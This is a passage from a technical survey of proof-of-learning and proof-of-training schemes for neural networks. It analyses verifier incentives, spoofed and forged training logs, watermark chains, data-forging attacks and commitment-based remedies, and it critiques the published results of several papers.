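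Because there is no penalty, a prover who fakes everything also risks almost nothing. In the experiments, a fully fabricated log took 170 seconds to produce, and each verifier spent 282 seconds checking it. A rational prover gains nothing by submitting such logs, but someone who wanted to clog the system could do so with little effort.

### Paying the verifiers to look

The calculation assumes that verifiers run the checks. If cheating is never profitable, rational provers don't cheat, and a verifier who knows this can report success without checking anything. Once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a verifier reports only "success" or "fail" and checking has any cost, no reward rule can make honesty on both sides stable, meaning that neither party gains by deviating alone.

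One protocol gives verifiers a reason to replay intervals by having the prover train a share η of them, 20% in the experiments, with one of two alternative seeds. These flagged intervals are real training with the batches in a different order, so they don't harm the model. The prover commits to a list of the flags, and verifiers earn a reward R₁ for each flag they identify correctly, including which alternative seed was used. If there were only one alternative seed, a verifier who saw the normal seed fail could report a flag without a second replay.

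Suppose training one interval costs c. A verifier replays each selected interval once, or twice if it has a flag, so if a fraction η of intervals have flags, the average cost is (1 + η)c. Zhao and colleagues print 1 + η/2, which doesn't follow from the cases they list. They require the reward for finding a flag, R₁, to be more than (2/η + 1)c, which is 11c at η = 0.2. If R₁ is 11c, an honest verifier earns an average of 2.2c per interval and spends 1.2c. A lazy verifier who always reports a normal interval pays a fine of 2R₁ for every missed flag and loses an average of 4.4c per interval.

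Five verifiers check the same intervals, and at least three have to agree. A cheating prover can present a false interval as a flag. Each honest verifier tries one of the two flag seeds, sees it fail, and reports the other without testing it. The reports are then effectively random, so three or more of the five match the prover's claim half the time. This raises the number of checks in the bound from 16 to 31. The verifiers need 60% more checks if one of them colludes with the prover, and four times as many if two do.

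Zhao and colleagues measured the overhead on small image classifiers trained for 1,000 intervals of one epoch each. With 50 intervals checked, each verifier took 171 seconds to verify an honest log, or 6.1% of the 2,782 seconds of training. The five verifiers together used 31%, since the overhead of at most a tenth that Zhao and colleagues report is per verifier. The verifiers must also be paid, and at 11c per flag their pay comes to about 55% of the training cost for 50 checks and 11% for ten.

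The communication figures are harder to accept. The reported figures for the CIFAR network are a model size of 163 megabytes and 658 megabytes sent to each verifier for 50 checks. Fifty pairs of 163-megabyte checkpoints would take about 16 gigabytes.

### Fixed seeds do not remove hardware noise

A proof-of-learning log already lists its batches, so the verifier's tolerance is there only to absorb hardware noise. A seed that fixes the batch order does not reduce that noise. Zhao and colleagues, however, trace the tolerance to the random choice of batches. They say that designated seeds replace the tolerance and that this stops the attacks of Zhang and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues.

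Their verification procedure checks whether the weights are exactly equal. They ran the experiments on a single computer with one type of graphics processor, where equality is much easier to achieve than across different people's machines. In a footnote they propose high precision and a tolerance too low for any "meaningful" attack, which again raises the question of how low the tolerance can go before honest provers fail. The payoff calculation holds if the tolerance can be set low enough. Otherwise, interpolated intervals pass the check, and a prover earns R for faking them with almost no work.

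The task does fix the training settings, as in OVIG, so a prover at least cannot declare a learning rate near zero.

### Attackers who would accept a loss

The payoff argument does not cover a prover who gains from a corrupted model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's training of a language model.

If a saboteur fakes one of 1,000 intervals and the verifiers check 50, they have a 5% chance of selecting the fake one. If the saboteur presents it as a flag, the verifiers miss it half the time even when they select it, so the risk of getting caught is 2.5%. With a reward of twice the training cost and no penalty, the expected loss is 5% of that cost. The fake interval can change the weights by any amount, and if it is the last one, the delivered model may be unrelated to the training before it.

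Zhao and colleagues show that a log with more than (2T/m)·ln(1/ε) false intervals, where T is the total number of intervals and m is the number checked, passes one verifier with probability at most ε. For 1,000 intervals, 50 checks and ε = 5%, the bound is 120 false intervals, or 12% of the run. To limit the damage that fewer false intervals could do, they suggest that the prover also publish a compressed version of each checkpoint, made by a random projection that roughly preserves distances. Verifiers could then spot unusually large updates and check those first. They leave the details to later work. Checking the largest updates as well as a random sample would catch the wholesale replacement of the model, but not a saboteur who keeps the false updates small.

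Incentive security also fits disputes over stolen models poorly, because it assumes that the prover could earn the same reward by training honestly. A thief can't, because training from scratch would produce different weights. Without a penalty for failing, a thief gains on average by submitting any log that costs less than the model's value times the log's chance of success.

### Later criticism

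Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) built on the scheme in *SEDULity* but pointed out that the seed in the earlier version did not include the prover's identity, so one party could claim another's training as its own. Zhao and colleagues have since added the identity to the seed.

The second criticism is that if five equal miners race to train the same model and only the first to finish wins, four-fifths of the computation is wasted. If everybody is honest, the fastest miner should always win, which gives the others a reason to cheat. Cao and colleagues instead let miners work on different tasks and give each miner a chance to add a block for every part of the training it completes. They keep the random checks and the flags, and prove that with suitable settings a rational miner trains everything honestly. Their evidence is this proof and simulations. Zhao and colleagues regard scheduling tasks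 as a separate problem from checking a single task.

Cao and colleagues also object that the check is interactive. It takes several rounds of messages, so slow connections delay it, and the prover sends the weights only to the verifiers. Someone who joins the network a year later cannot repeat the check and has to trust the verifiers' verdict, whereas anyone can recheck a Bitcoin puzzle at any time. But because the check is interactive, the prover cannot predict which intervals will be checked until it has committed to the log. A check that anyone can repeat later needs another source of randomness, one the prover can neither foresee nor influence by submitting a slightly different log.

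## Can a spoof be built from genuine training steps?

Every forged log described so far contains at least one false step, which a strict enough check of the whole log would find. A stochastic spoof contains only genuine training steps, so replaying them cannot expose it. Fang and colleagues looked for a way to make such a log with little computation and did not find one.

### Whether the final weights are a shortcut

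At least one genuine log ending at the stolen weights exists, because the owner has it. What matters is how much computation a thief needs to find one, given the final weights W_T but not the log. Precedence holds if the thief needs at least as much as training took. Fang and colleagues call this the cheapness assumption and write it as

E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

F is any algorithm that takes the training data D and the stolen weights and returns a valid log. C is the cost, and P is a log that honest training produced on its way to W_T. Both sides are averages because training is random. An algorithm is called c-cheap if its average cost is below c times the honest average, for some c below 1. For the ResNet-20 run, a 0.1-cheap algorithm would average fewer than 23,400 forward passes. The assumption is that no c-cheap algorithm exists.

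C is clearly meant to count the work of making the log, but formally it depends only on the log itself. A thief who found a full-length genuine log by some shortcut would get the same value of C as the owner who trained for it, and only short logs would have a low C.

No one knows whether c-cheap algorithms exist for deep networks, so Fang and colleagues derived two properties that any such algorithm would have. Both follow from a standard inequality that limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average. Suppose the compute needed to produce honest logs has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and a thief's logs always take half the average. That is five standard deviations below the average, so at most 4% of honest logs can take that little compute.

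The stability lemma generalises this. With probability of at least two-thirds, a cheap algorithm's logs fall in a set that honest training hits with probability of at most

Var(C(P)) / (E(1 − c) + a)²

where E is the average honest cost and a grows with the spread of the thief's own costs. The plus sign should be a minus. As printed, a thief with more erratic costs would be easier to tell from an honest trainer, when the argument in the proof gives the opposite. They suggest that a verifier might use this property to detect spoofs, but the verifier would have to know how honest logs ending at W_T are distributed, and usually sees only one log from each party.

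The query lemma covers someone who keeps drawing honest logs until one happens to need little compute. In the example, a two-in-three chance of success takes at least 27 draws, and each draw is a whole training run, so this is no shortcut. But neither lemma limits a thief who uses W_T to construct the log, and the assumption has to exclude that thief.

### Where independent runs end

A thief who retrains from scratch will not reach the stolen weights by chance. Fang and colleagues measured the reference distance between independently trained models for both of their test networks, over 30 pairs of runs.

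| Network | Average distance between two runs | Length of one run's weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 71.47 | 55.48 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 58.06 | 44.62 |

In both cases the angle between two weight vectors is about 80 degrees. The distances vary little, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the true distance is zero, with p-values below 10⁻⁷², but hardware noise alone would cause that rejection. Comparing the distances with replay error, which is about 2.4 for a 100-step interval of ResNet-20, is more useful.

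This result means that a thief needs W_T to aim at it. It does not measure how much W_T helps.

If a model's loss is convex and has a single minimum, every training run that converges ends at the same weights, wherever it began. Anyone who trains honestly on the same data, including a would-be thief, can therefore get the owner's exact model without stealing it. For the one-weight loss w²/2, a genuine step with a learning rate of 1 goes from any starting point to the minimum, so a valid log can be one step long. A deep network has many minima, and nobody knows whether knowing the weights at one of them makes it easier to find a training path that leads there.

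### Steering genuine steps towards a target

Jia and colleagues had found that undoing training steps one at a time takes more computation than training, so Fang and colleagues tried to steer ordinary training forwards instead.

They first considered reordering the data. The update from a batch is the average of the updates from its individual images, so they tested the images separately. For every training image, they trained a model for one step on that image alone and measured whether it had moved closer to the stolen weights. They did this with freshly initialised models and with models already trained for up to 200 epochs on labels from the stolen network. No image moved either kind of model closer. They inferred that reordering was unlikely to work, but did not report a complete reordering attack.

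The inference is weaker than it looks. Let u be the vector from the attacker's weights to the stolen ones and v an update. The squared distance after the update is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − 2u·v + ‖v‖²

so the update helps only if 2u·v is larger than ‖v‖². Suppose each image's update moves the weights 0.005 towards the target and 1 sideways. At a distance of 71.4, the first term is 0.71 and the second is 1, so every single image moves the model away. If the sideways parts are unrelated, averaging 128 such updates shrinks the sideways movement to about 0.09, whose square is 0.008, and the batch moves the model closer. A lower learning rate has the same effect. Real gradients may have no such component towards the target, but this test could not have detected a small one. A genuine path also doesn't have to get closer at every step.

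The second approach synthesised the data. It alternated between adjusting artificial images to shorten the distance to the stolen weights and training the model on those images in the ordinary way. On both CIFAR tasks the two objectives often conflicted, with one loss rising while the other fell. The plots scale both losses to run from 0 to 1, so they show the conflict but not how close the model came to the stolen weights.

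In a third experiment, the attacker controlled the optimizer, which the rules of proof-of-learning do not allow. Some optimizers speed up training by combining several past updates with calculated coefficients. The attacker chose the coefficients that brought the weights nearest to W_T and planned to present them as ordinary settings. With ten such combinations per epoch on ResNet-20, the distance to W_T fell steadily but was still far from zero after 200 epochs, when the attacker had done as much computation as an honest trainer. This may be because the full run has only 78,000 updates, while the network has 270,000 weights. If the updates point in directions unrelated to the target, even the best combination of all 78,000 leaves about 84% of the distance.

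Fang and colleagues report that these attacks failed. They believe no stochastic spoof of a deep network currently exists, but add that other attacks may exist and that progress in learning theory would probably produce them. They tried three kinds of algorithm on two image classifiers, but a proof of impossibility would have to cover every algorithm that uses W_T. The results do suggest that simple greedy steering is not enough to produce a spoof.

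### Settling precedence with a date

A timestamp can establish which log came first without any assumption about learning. If the owner publishes a signature of the log when training ends, the verifier can reject any later log that ends at the same weights, even if all its steps are genuine. Fang and colleagues recommend timestamps for this reason and to guard against copied logs. Their distance measurements show that two honest runs of a deep network do not end at the same weights, so whoever publishes the same weights second must have had access to the first party's model. With a convex model, honest runs can end at the same weights, so rejecting the later log could penalize a stranger who trained honestly.

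The rule works only if the owner publishes first. Suppose the owner finishes training in March but registers nothing, a thief copies the weights in April and registers a forged log in May, and the owner registers in June. The thief now has the earlier date, because the dates record publication and not training. To decide which log is genuine, the court has to replay them, and the result again depends on the replay's tolerance. If the thief's log is a stochastic spoof, both logs pass, and a court that goes by date chooses the wrong party. An owner can narrow this gap by publishing a hash of every checkpoint during training, since a thief who copies the finished weights has no dates that early, but this doesn't help an owner who registers late.

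The thief can also change the model slightly so that the two logs no longer end at exactly the same weights. The court then needs a rule for how close the weights must be to suggest copying. Unrelated networks are 71 apart, so a distance of 5 would be strong evidence. But a thief can greatly increase the distance, without changing any prediction, by reordering the neurons inside a layer together with their connections. A court would have to undo such reorderings before comparing the weights.

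### Choosing between rival training records

Later schemes were designed to identify the owner by other means. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a court that receives several training records for the same model and has to pick the honest one. An attacker succeeds if the court picks a forged record over the honest one and the forgery took less running time than training. The attacker knows the model, the training data, the code and even the random seed.

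Chang and colleagues limit this attacker with two assumptions. The first is that any training program that leads from honest starting weights to the stolen model takes more computation than the owner's training did, unless the program moves towards that model whatever data it receives. The second is that finding data to make a training step produce a chosen update takes more computation than running the step. Together, the assumptions rule out a stochastic spoof made with an ordinary training program, so Chang and colleagues assume an answer to a question that Fang and colleagues left open. They justify the first assumption by arguing that honest trainers already use the best algorithms available, so it would fail if the owner had trained inefficiently.

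They then study four attacks on the remaining ground.

1. The attacker adds a term to the loss that pulls the weights towards the stolen model, as Jia and colleagues had considered, but submits the training code as an executable program. A verifier cannot easily see what is inside it.
2. The attacker uses interpolated checkpoints and a near-zero learning rate, as in the infinitesimal update attack.
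3. The attacker interpolates the checkpoints and supplies no training data, for use where the verifier may not ask for any.
4. The attacker starts at the stolen weights, trains back towards the owner's initial weights on wrongly labelled data, and reverses the order of the checkpoints.

The first attack is the closest anyone has come to a stochastic spoof. The program produces every checkpoint, so the log passes a replay at any tolerance that honest logs pass. A verifier can exclude the attack only with a rule about which programs count as training, such as the public list of accepted algorithms that Jia and colleagues require.

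Chang and colleagues used the fourth attack against provenance of training, a 2023 scheme that checks six statistical properties of the logged weights without seeing any data. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the honest and forged records had identical values for five of the properties. The sixth, the largest distance between consecutive checkpoints, should be smaller for the honest record, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one. They had given the attacker the full dataset and the owner's starting weights, which is more than the scheme's designers allowed, and they had saved checkpoints every five epochs instead of every epoch. The scheme therefore fails under those conditions, which could well occur with public data.

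Their own scheme is based on the idea that a forged record depends less on the data, because a pull towards the stolen weights works with any data. They state this as a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof requires the pull to reduce the entropy of each update. But in a log of plain gradient descent with a checkpoint at every step, the pull adds the same vector to every possible update from a given checkpoint, and adding a constant leaves entropy unchanged. The theorem therefore does not follow for their first attack in this simple case.

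The verifier can't measure mutual information in so many dimensions, so it tests whether it can recover useful data from the record. It receives the checkpoints and the training program but no training data. After checking the starting weights, it makes a small set of artificial images and adjusts them over 300 rounds until training on them reproduces stretches of the logged path. It then trains three new networks on those images and measures their accuracy on real test images. The record whose images give the highest average accuracy wins.

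The experiments used seven forged records for each combination of three networks and two datasets. Chang and colleagues divided the accuracy for the honest record by the accuracy for the best forgery. A ratio below 1 means the court would choose the thief.

| Network and dataset | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
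| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-100 | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest set of images, the honest record always scored higher than the forgeries. With smaller sets, at least one forgery scored higher than the honest record in six of the ten results. Some of the differences are small. A ratio of 1.07, for example, could mean 42.8% for the honest record and 40% for the forgery. In most settings, the forgery with the pull in the loss was the hardest to distinguish from the honest record, and the theorem is also weakest for that forgery. The ratios improve with larger networks and harder data. Chang and colleagues consider this promising for commercial models, but they tested nothing larger than ResNet-34.

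All of Chang and colleagues' evidence comes from attacks that they chose and ran themselves. They took all four from earlier work, so none aims at the score that this scheme's verifier computes. A thief who has the training data could, for instance, include some genuine training so that the verifier recovers better images, and then steer the rest of the log towards the stolen weights. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the implementation has no strict security proof and that a wrong choice could have serious legal consequences. The contest format also needs the owner to take part, because a thief who submits the only record has the highest score.

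### Watermarks chained through training

*PoLO* replaces replay with a chain of watermarks, one for each stage, or shard, of training. The verifier first gives the prover a secret random number. The prover hashes this number with the current checkpoint, the shard number and the prover's identity, and the hash determines a string of bits and their positions in the network. Training continues with an extra loss term that pushes the weights to encode the bits. The shard is complete when 99% of the bits are readable, and the new checkpoint then determines the next watermark.

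To check a shard, the verifier takes the checkpoints at its two ends and uses the first to work out which bits the second should contain. It accepts if at least 70% match and the model is accurate enough on a public test set. In the experiments, checking all the shards took between 1.4% and 20% of the time needed to train the model and make the proof, though the range in the abstract is 1.5% to 10%.

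The formal security goal is defined as a game. The attacker receives all the owner's checkpoints and must submit a different pair that passes verification, using less work than training one shard honestly. As written, the game is easy to win. The attacker can take a genuine pair and change the last digit of one weight in the second checkpoint, which produces a different pair with almost no work and leaves the watermark readable. This forgery would not help a thief, because it would still carry the owner's identity, but the definition should have required a proof in someone else's name. *PoLO* argues informally that the chain is secure but does not prove it.

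Forging reportedly takes 1.1 to 4 times as long as honest generation, but that range comes from one attack that the designers built. The attacker has the training data and fine-tunes every checkpoint to embed a new watermark and wear away the old one. This took between 1.03 and 4.5 times as long as honest generation across 24 combinations of network, dataset and watermark length, and at most 13% longer in eight of them.

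The time a forgery takes depends largely on the number of fine-tuning rounds, which the designers themselves set at three for 1,024-bit watermarks and five for 2,048-bit ones. The fastest 1,024-bit forgery took 1.04 times as long as honest training. If two rounds were enough and the time fell in proportion, it would take about 0.7 times as long as honest training and count as a successful spoof.

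These forgeries largely pass the check. The attacker's watermark typically matched more than 95% of its bits, and accuracy stayed within about six percentage points of the original. The owner's defence is that their watermark survives underneath, with between 64% and 98% of its bits intact. But in four of the 24 combinations it fell below the 70% that the verifier requires, so the owner's claim would fail as well. A lower threshold would fix this, because random bits match at least 60% of a 512-bit watermark only about three times in a million, and all four of these watermarks were above 63%. A surviving watermark could also show whose model came first without a date, since the thief's model contains both watermarks and the owner's original contains only one.

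The second attack overwrites selected weights directly, without any training data. It took at most 6% of the time needed for honest training, but accuracy fell sharply, for example from 89% to 48% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 72% to 40% for a larger one on 200 classes of images. A strict accuracy test rejects such models at the end of training. The test can't be as strict for the first shards, because honest models are also inaccurate early on, so a thief might overwrite the early checkpoints with little computation and fine-tune only the late ones. A thief could also overwrite the weights and then train briefly to repair the damage. *PoLO* doesn't report results for either of these variants.

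The designers also applied the scheme to language models of up to eight billion parameters, where the watermark consists of the signs of a small set of selected parameters. They measured how long this takes but did not try to forge the watermark. A thief who knows which parameters would be selected for a proof in their own name could simply set those signs, but no one has tested whether this would reduce the model's quality.

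The economic argument assumes a marketplace that refuses to list any model without a registered watermark, so a thief earns nothing by removing the owner's mark. *PoLO* does not cover theft by insiders or sales outside such markets. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning partly to counter insiders who copy the weights.

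## Logs that name the wrong training data, and commitments as a remedy

In the attacks described so far, the forger claims credit for training that never took place. An owner who did train a model may want to falsify its log to hide which data was used. European privacy law lets people ask for their data to be erased, and a company may then have to show that it has retrained its model without that data. Retraining is expensive, so a dishonest company would rather keep the model and falsify the log.

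Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a company could alter a training log to hide that a model was trained on a particular example. In this method, which they called forging, the company keeps every checkpoint and replaces each batch that contains the unwanted example with another batch that leads to almost the same next checkpoint. Forging undermines the log as evidence of which data a model was trained on. Thudi and colleagues say it is not an attack on proof-of-learning as a defence against theft, because it requires the whole log, which an owner has and a thief does not.

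### Why a different batch can give the same update

An update is an average over the examples in a batch, and averages of many random draws resemble one another. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights, and let μ be the mean update. The average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality

P(‖u(B) − μ‖ ≥ r) ≤ σ²/(b r²)

where u(B) is the update from batch B. If the original batch and its replacement both give updates within r of μ, the two updates are within 2r of each other, and the forged step passes at any tolerance of 2r or more. A forger who can choose among n independent batches finds a suitable one with probability of at least 1 − (σ²/(br²))ⁿ. Thudi and colleagues multiply these probabilities over all the steps and conclude that, as batches grow without limit, forging succeeds at any tolerance above zero.

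The bound is informative only when b is larger than σ²/r². If the updates from single examples have a spread of 0.01 and r is 10⁻⁶, b has to exceed 100 million. The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. The theorem therefore shows that forgeries exist for large enough batches, but not whether they exist for the batch sizes people use.

To find them in practice, Thudi and colleagues used a simple search for each step that involves the unwanted example.

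1. Draw n examples at random from the rest of the dataset.
2. Form M random batches from them.
3. Compute the update for each batch and keep the one that lands closest to the logged checkpoint.

Each forged step takes M gradient computations, and the forger has to repeat the search every epoch because the example comes up once in each. In the 78,000-step ResNet-20 run, with M = 100, removing one image would mean forging 200 steps with 20,000 gradient computations. Removing four would take more computation than retraining honestly, though the owner would still keep the original model.

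On LeNet5, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,000, the forged steps were about 10⁻⁶ from the logged checkpoints. Larger batches greatly reduced this error, but drawing from more examples or swapping single images in the best batch hardly helped. When the forger could use only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

Thudi and colleagues did not compare these errors with hardware noise. Jia and colleagues' figure for the single-step replay error on ResNet-20 comes to about 0.07, which is about 700 times the largest of these forging errors. A verifier who set the tolerance from that figure would accept all of the forgeries.

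### Forged batches compared with rounding noise

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), at IBM Research and Trinity College Dublin, later measured both quantities in the same experiments. Their paper, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, sets up the attack as a game. The verifier picks a random step of a log, and the forger must supply a different batch of valid examples for it. The verifier then runs the step on its own hardware and accepts if the result is within the tolerance.

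The honest error comes mainly from auto-tuning. Before running an operation, the software times several versions of it and picks the fastest, and the versions add the rounded numbers in different orders. Suliman and colleagues trained four networks, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, on tables, digits, photographs and film reviews. They logged a checkpoint at every step, replayed each step ten times and recorded the largest error. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ and did not clearly depend on the size of the network or the batch.

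That is at least 70,000 times smaller than the ResNet-20 figure. The two experiments used different networks and software, which may explain part of the gap. At the smaller noise level, forging looks much less promising.

| Number format | Largest honest replay error | Forging a whole batch | Forging one example in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | At least 10,000 times the honest error | 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
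| 16-bit (float16) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 10,000 times | Varies widely |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times | 1 to 10 times |

Forging a single example is easier because the other examples in the batch stay the same. The error is also small when the example's loss is small, because its gradient is then small too and any other easy example can take its place. Early in training most gradients are large, and the search finds no good substitute. The forger has to replace the example in every epoch, so whether the log passes depends on the hardest replacement. Two later versions of the search, one faster and one that swaps each example for its nearest neighbour in the same class, did no better.

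Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks cannot fool a verifier who has measured the noise. Forgers come closest with bfloat16, a format that developers of large models commonly use.

Measuring the noise is difficult, though, when the verifier doesn't have the prover's hardware. On LeNet, replaying a log gave an error of about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. A verifier who calibrated on one machine would reject an honest owner who had trained on another. Switching auto-tuning off reduced the error to zero on the same hardware but raised it to 10⁻⁶ across the two types. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues hold that replay is deterministic and that a verifier should accept no error. Suliman and colleagues agree that this works if the original hardware and software are available, but consider it unrealistic as a general rule.

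### Exact forgeries

A forged batch with exactly the same gradient as the original would pass at any tolerance that lets honest logs pass. Suliman and colleagues studied whether such a batch can exist for a fully connected network, in which each unit receives every value from the previous layer.

With one example per batch, they prove that it cannot. In the first layer, the gradient for a weight is the input value multiplied by a factor for the receiving unit, and the gradient for that unit's bias is the factor alone. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient recovers the input value, as long as the factor is nonzero for at least one unit.

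With larger batches, exact forgeries can exist. Suppose each example has d input values, the batch has b examples and the first layer has d₁ units. The forger may add a small change to every input value, which gives db unknowns. The changes must not alter what the first layer passes on, which takes d₁b equations, and they must cancel out in the first layer's gradient, which takes another d₁d. All the equations are linear, so there are infinitely many solutions whenever

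db > d₁(d + b)

For CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, this forgery allows at most 122 units in the first layer. Suliman and colleagues built one for a network with eight hidden units and a batch of 32 digits, with an error of about 10⁻⁷, no more than rounding noise. For single-layer networks, they could also change the labels.

These solutions are lists of real numbers, but a valid pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255 and a valid label names one class. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that meets these limits. Rounding a solution to valid pixels would shift each value by up to 0.2% of its range, which would probably ruin a match as close as 10⁻⁷. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid exact forgeries is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) develops a quantitative theory of forging that does not depend on numerical precision, and its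 results support the view that forgeries are hard to make and possible to detect.

### Hashing the data during training or afterwards

A verifier with a tight tolerance can catch current forgeries only in the steps it replays. Commitments instead limit when the prover can change the data. In the original protocol, the prover publishes the batch hashes only after training, so it can first search for replacement batches, then hash those and publish a consistent log.

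Publishing each hash during training makes the prover commit to its data earlier. The prover could combine every new hash with the previous ones, so that nobody can later replace a batch without changing every hash published after it. If someone asks a year later for their data to be deleted, the batches containing it are already on record. As with hashed checkpoints, the early dates also help a model's owner against a thief.

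Thudi and colleagues doubt that banning changes to logs would be enough, because the owner can present a forged log as a new one. In a deletion case, however, the verifier may know the old weights. Retraining from the same start with nearly the same batches should produce weights far from the old ones, since hardware noise alone makes full runs diverge. A new log that ends at the old weights would therefore show that the owner had not retrained.

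A commitment shows that data have not changed since a certain time, but it does not show that they are genuine, since a prover can commit to images that have already been altered. Similarly, Thudi and colleagues think that even a proof of exactly which data entered each computation would need controls on where the data came from, because an owner could otherwise run the proof on the forged batch.

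Keeping the data private until a challenge doesn't stop a thief who has similar images, and it leaves the verifier unable to tell whether the hashed data are photographs or noise. Plain hashes also leak some information, because anyone with a copy of a text can hash it and check whether it is on the list. The prover can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each item before hashing it.

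### Deriving the starting weights and batch order from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stronger link between the data and the training run. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number of the prover's choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

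The value s seeds two public random generators. One produces the starting weights, and the other produces the order in which training uses the data. A verifier who has only the hashes can recompute s and check that the log begins at the right weights.

Changing one bit of one training item gives completely different starting weights and batch order. An owner who removes a person's data from the record therefore gets a seed that no longer matches the logged starting weights, whether or not the owner published anything during training. The forger of a stolen model faces a circular problem, because altering images to suit particular checkpoints requires knowing the checkpoints, but altering the images changes the starting weights and batch order. Choi and colleagues note that images that worked at almost any weights would avoid this problem, but they know of no way to make them.

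The seed also prevents the prover from rearranging the starting weights to lie close to the stolen ones. The prover can try about four billion values of s_rand, but in so many dimensions, random starting weights are all about equally far from the stolen weights. For ResNet-20, the best of four billion would be at a distance of roughly 71.0 instead of 71.4, whereas rearranging brought the distance down to about 24.

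Assuming a fixed tolerance that admits honest logs, the remedies compare as follows.

| Attack | Data hashed after training | Data hashed during training | Start and order derived from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images altered to suit a stolen model | Passes | Passes unless the owner's hashes are older | Fails |
| Interpolated checkpoints with a near-zero learning rate | Passes | Passes unless the owner's hashes are older | Passes |
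| Batch replaced after training | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The near-zero learning rate still works because the forger can interpolate from the prescribed start.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that, for deep networks, it is very hard for a prover to find another dataset and seed that lead to the same final weights through honest training. The units in a layer of 256 can be reordered in about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways without changing the network's behaviour. Training treats all these versions alike, so a random start is equally likely to end near any of them. If most of them are far apart, the chance of ending near a chosen one is negligible. Choi and colleagues leave that condition to later work. The argument fails for linear models, which can have a single minimum.

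### When the prover must report the true training run

A regulator who wants to know what a model was trained on needs a proof that resists even forgers who use more computation than training took, since a developer with something to hide may be willing to do that. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described this problem as part of a plan for verifying compliance with rules on very large training runs. The prover has trained a model and must hand over the true training transcript, meaning the data, the settings and the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues call this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and point out that Shavit defines it without solving it.

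Shavit assumes a prover who would break the rules only if the violation could go unnoticed. Each chip's built-in software saves the part of the network held in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. It does this at random moments so that the prover cannot load false weights just before a snapshot. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips, and the prover must supply a transcript that explains each snapshot. For an owner of 100,000 chips and a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days.

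The snapshot is a commitment made during training by a device the prover is not supposed to control. The verifier must establish that the transcript would have produced the snapshot and that no other valid transcript could have. Shavit considers it plausible, but does not prove, that a second valid transcript would be very hard to find. A log made by data forging keeps the true checkpoints and changes only the batches, so it agrees with every snapshot. The snapshots commit the prover to a sequence of weights but not to the data, so the verifier also needs a tight replay or a seeded data order to establish which data was used.

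### Testing what the model has memorised

Choi and colleagues worked on a narrower version, Proof-of-Training-Data, which leaves out verifying the settings. They look for a cheap test that a verifier can apply to every interval, since replay is affordable for only a few. It uses the fact that a network does better on data it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define memorisation as

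M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

The change in M from one checkpoint to the next should be largest in the interval when the model trained on d. Experiments confirmed this for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The pattern appeared even in a 1% sample of the data.

The verifier can test whether the claimed order fits the checkpoints by counting how many sampled examples from an interval have a change above the median for the whole dataset. If the order were wrong, each example would have an even chance of being above the median, and the probability of counting 600 or more out of 1,000 would be less than one in a billion.

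A second calculation estimates how much of the claimed data the prover skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so 10% of them should fall within the lowest tenth of changes for held-out data. If a fraction κ of an interval's data was skipped, at least 0.1κ of all its claimed examples should fall there. Dividing the observed share by 10% therefore gives an upper limit on κ. If 2% of the examples fall in the lowest tenth, the prover skipped at most about 20%. (The printed formula has an inequality the wrong way round and would count the highest tenth instead.)

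With a 1% sample, these tests take 1.3% as much computation as training. Replaying one of the 18 intervals takes 5.6%, so in the full protocol the verifier replays only intervals that fail a memorisation test, intervals with unusual jumps in the weights or the held-out loss, and a few random ones.

A memorisation test can detect forgeries that random and top-Q checking miss, and it doesn't require a replay. The filler in a blindfold log, the idle intervals that pad a spliced log and the interpolated checkpoints of the infinitesimal update attack all list data that had no effect on the weights. To pass the test, the forger would have to train each false checkpoint on the data listed for it, which requires much of the computation of honest training and moves the weights noticeably.

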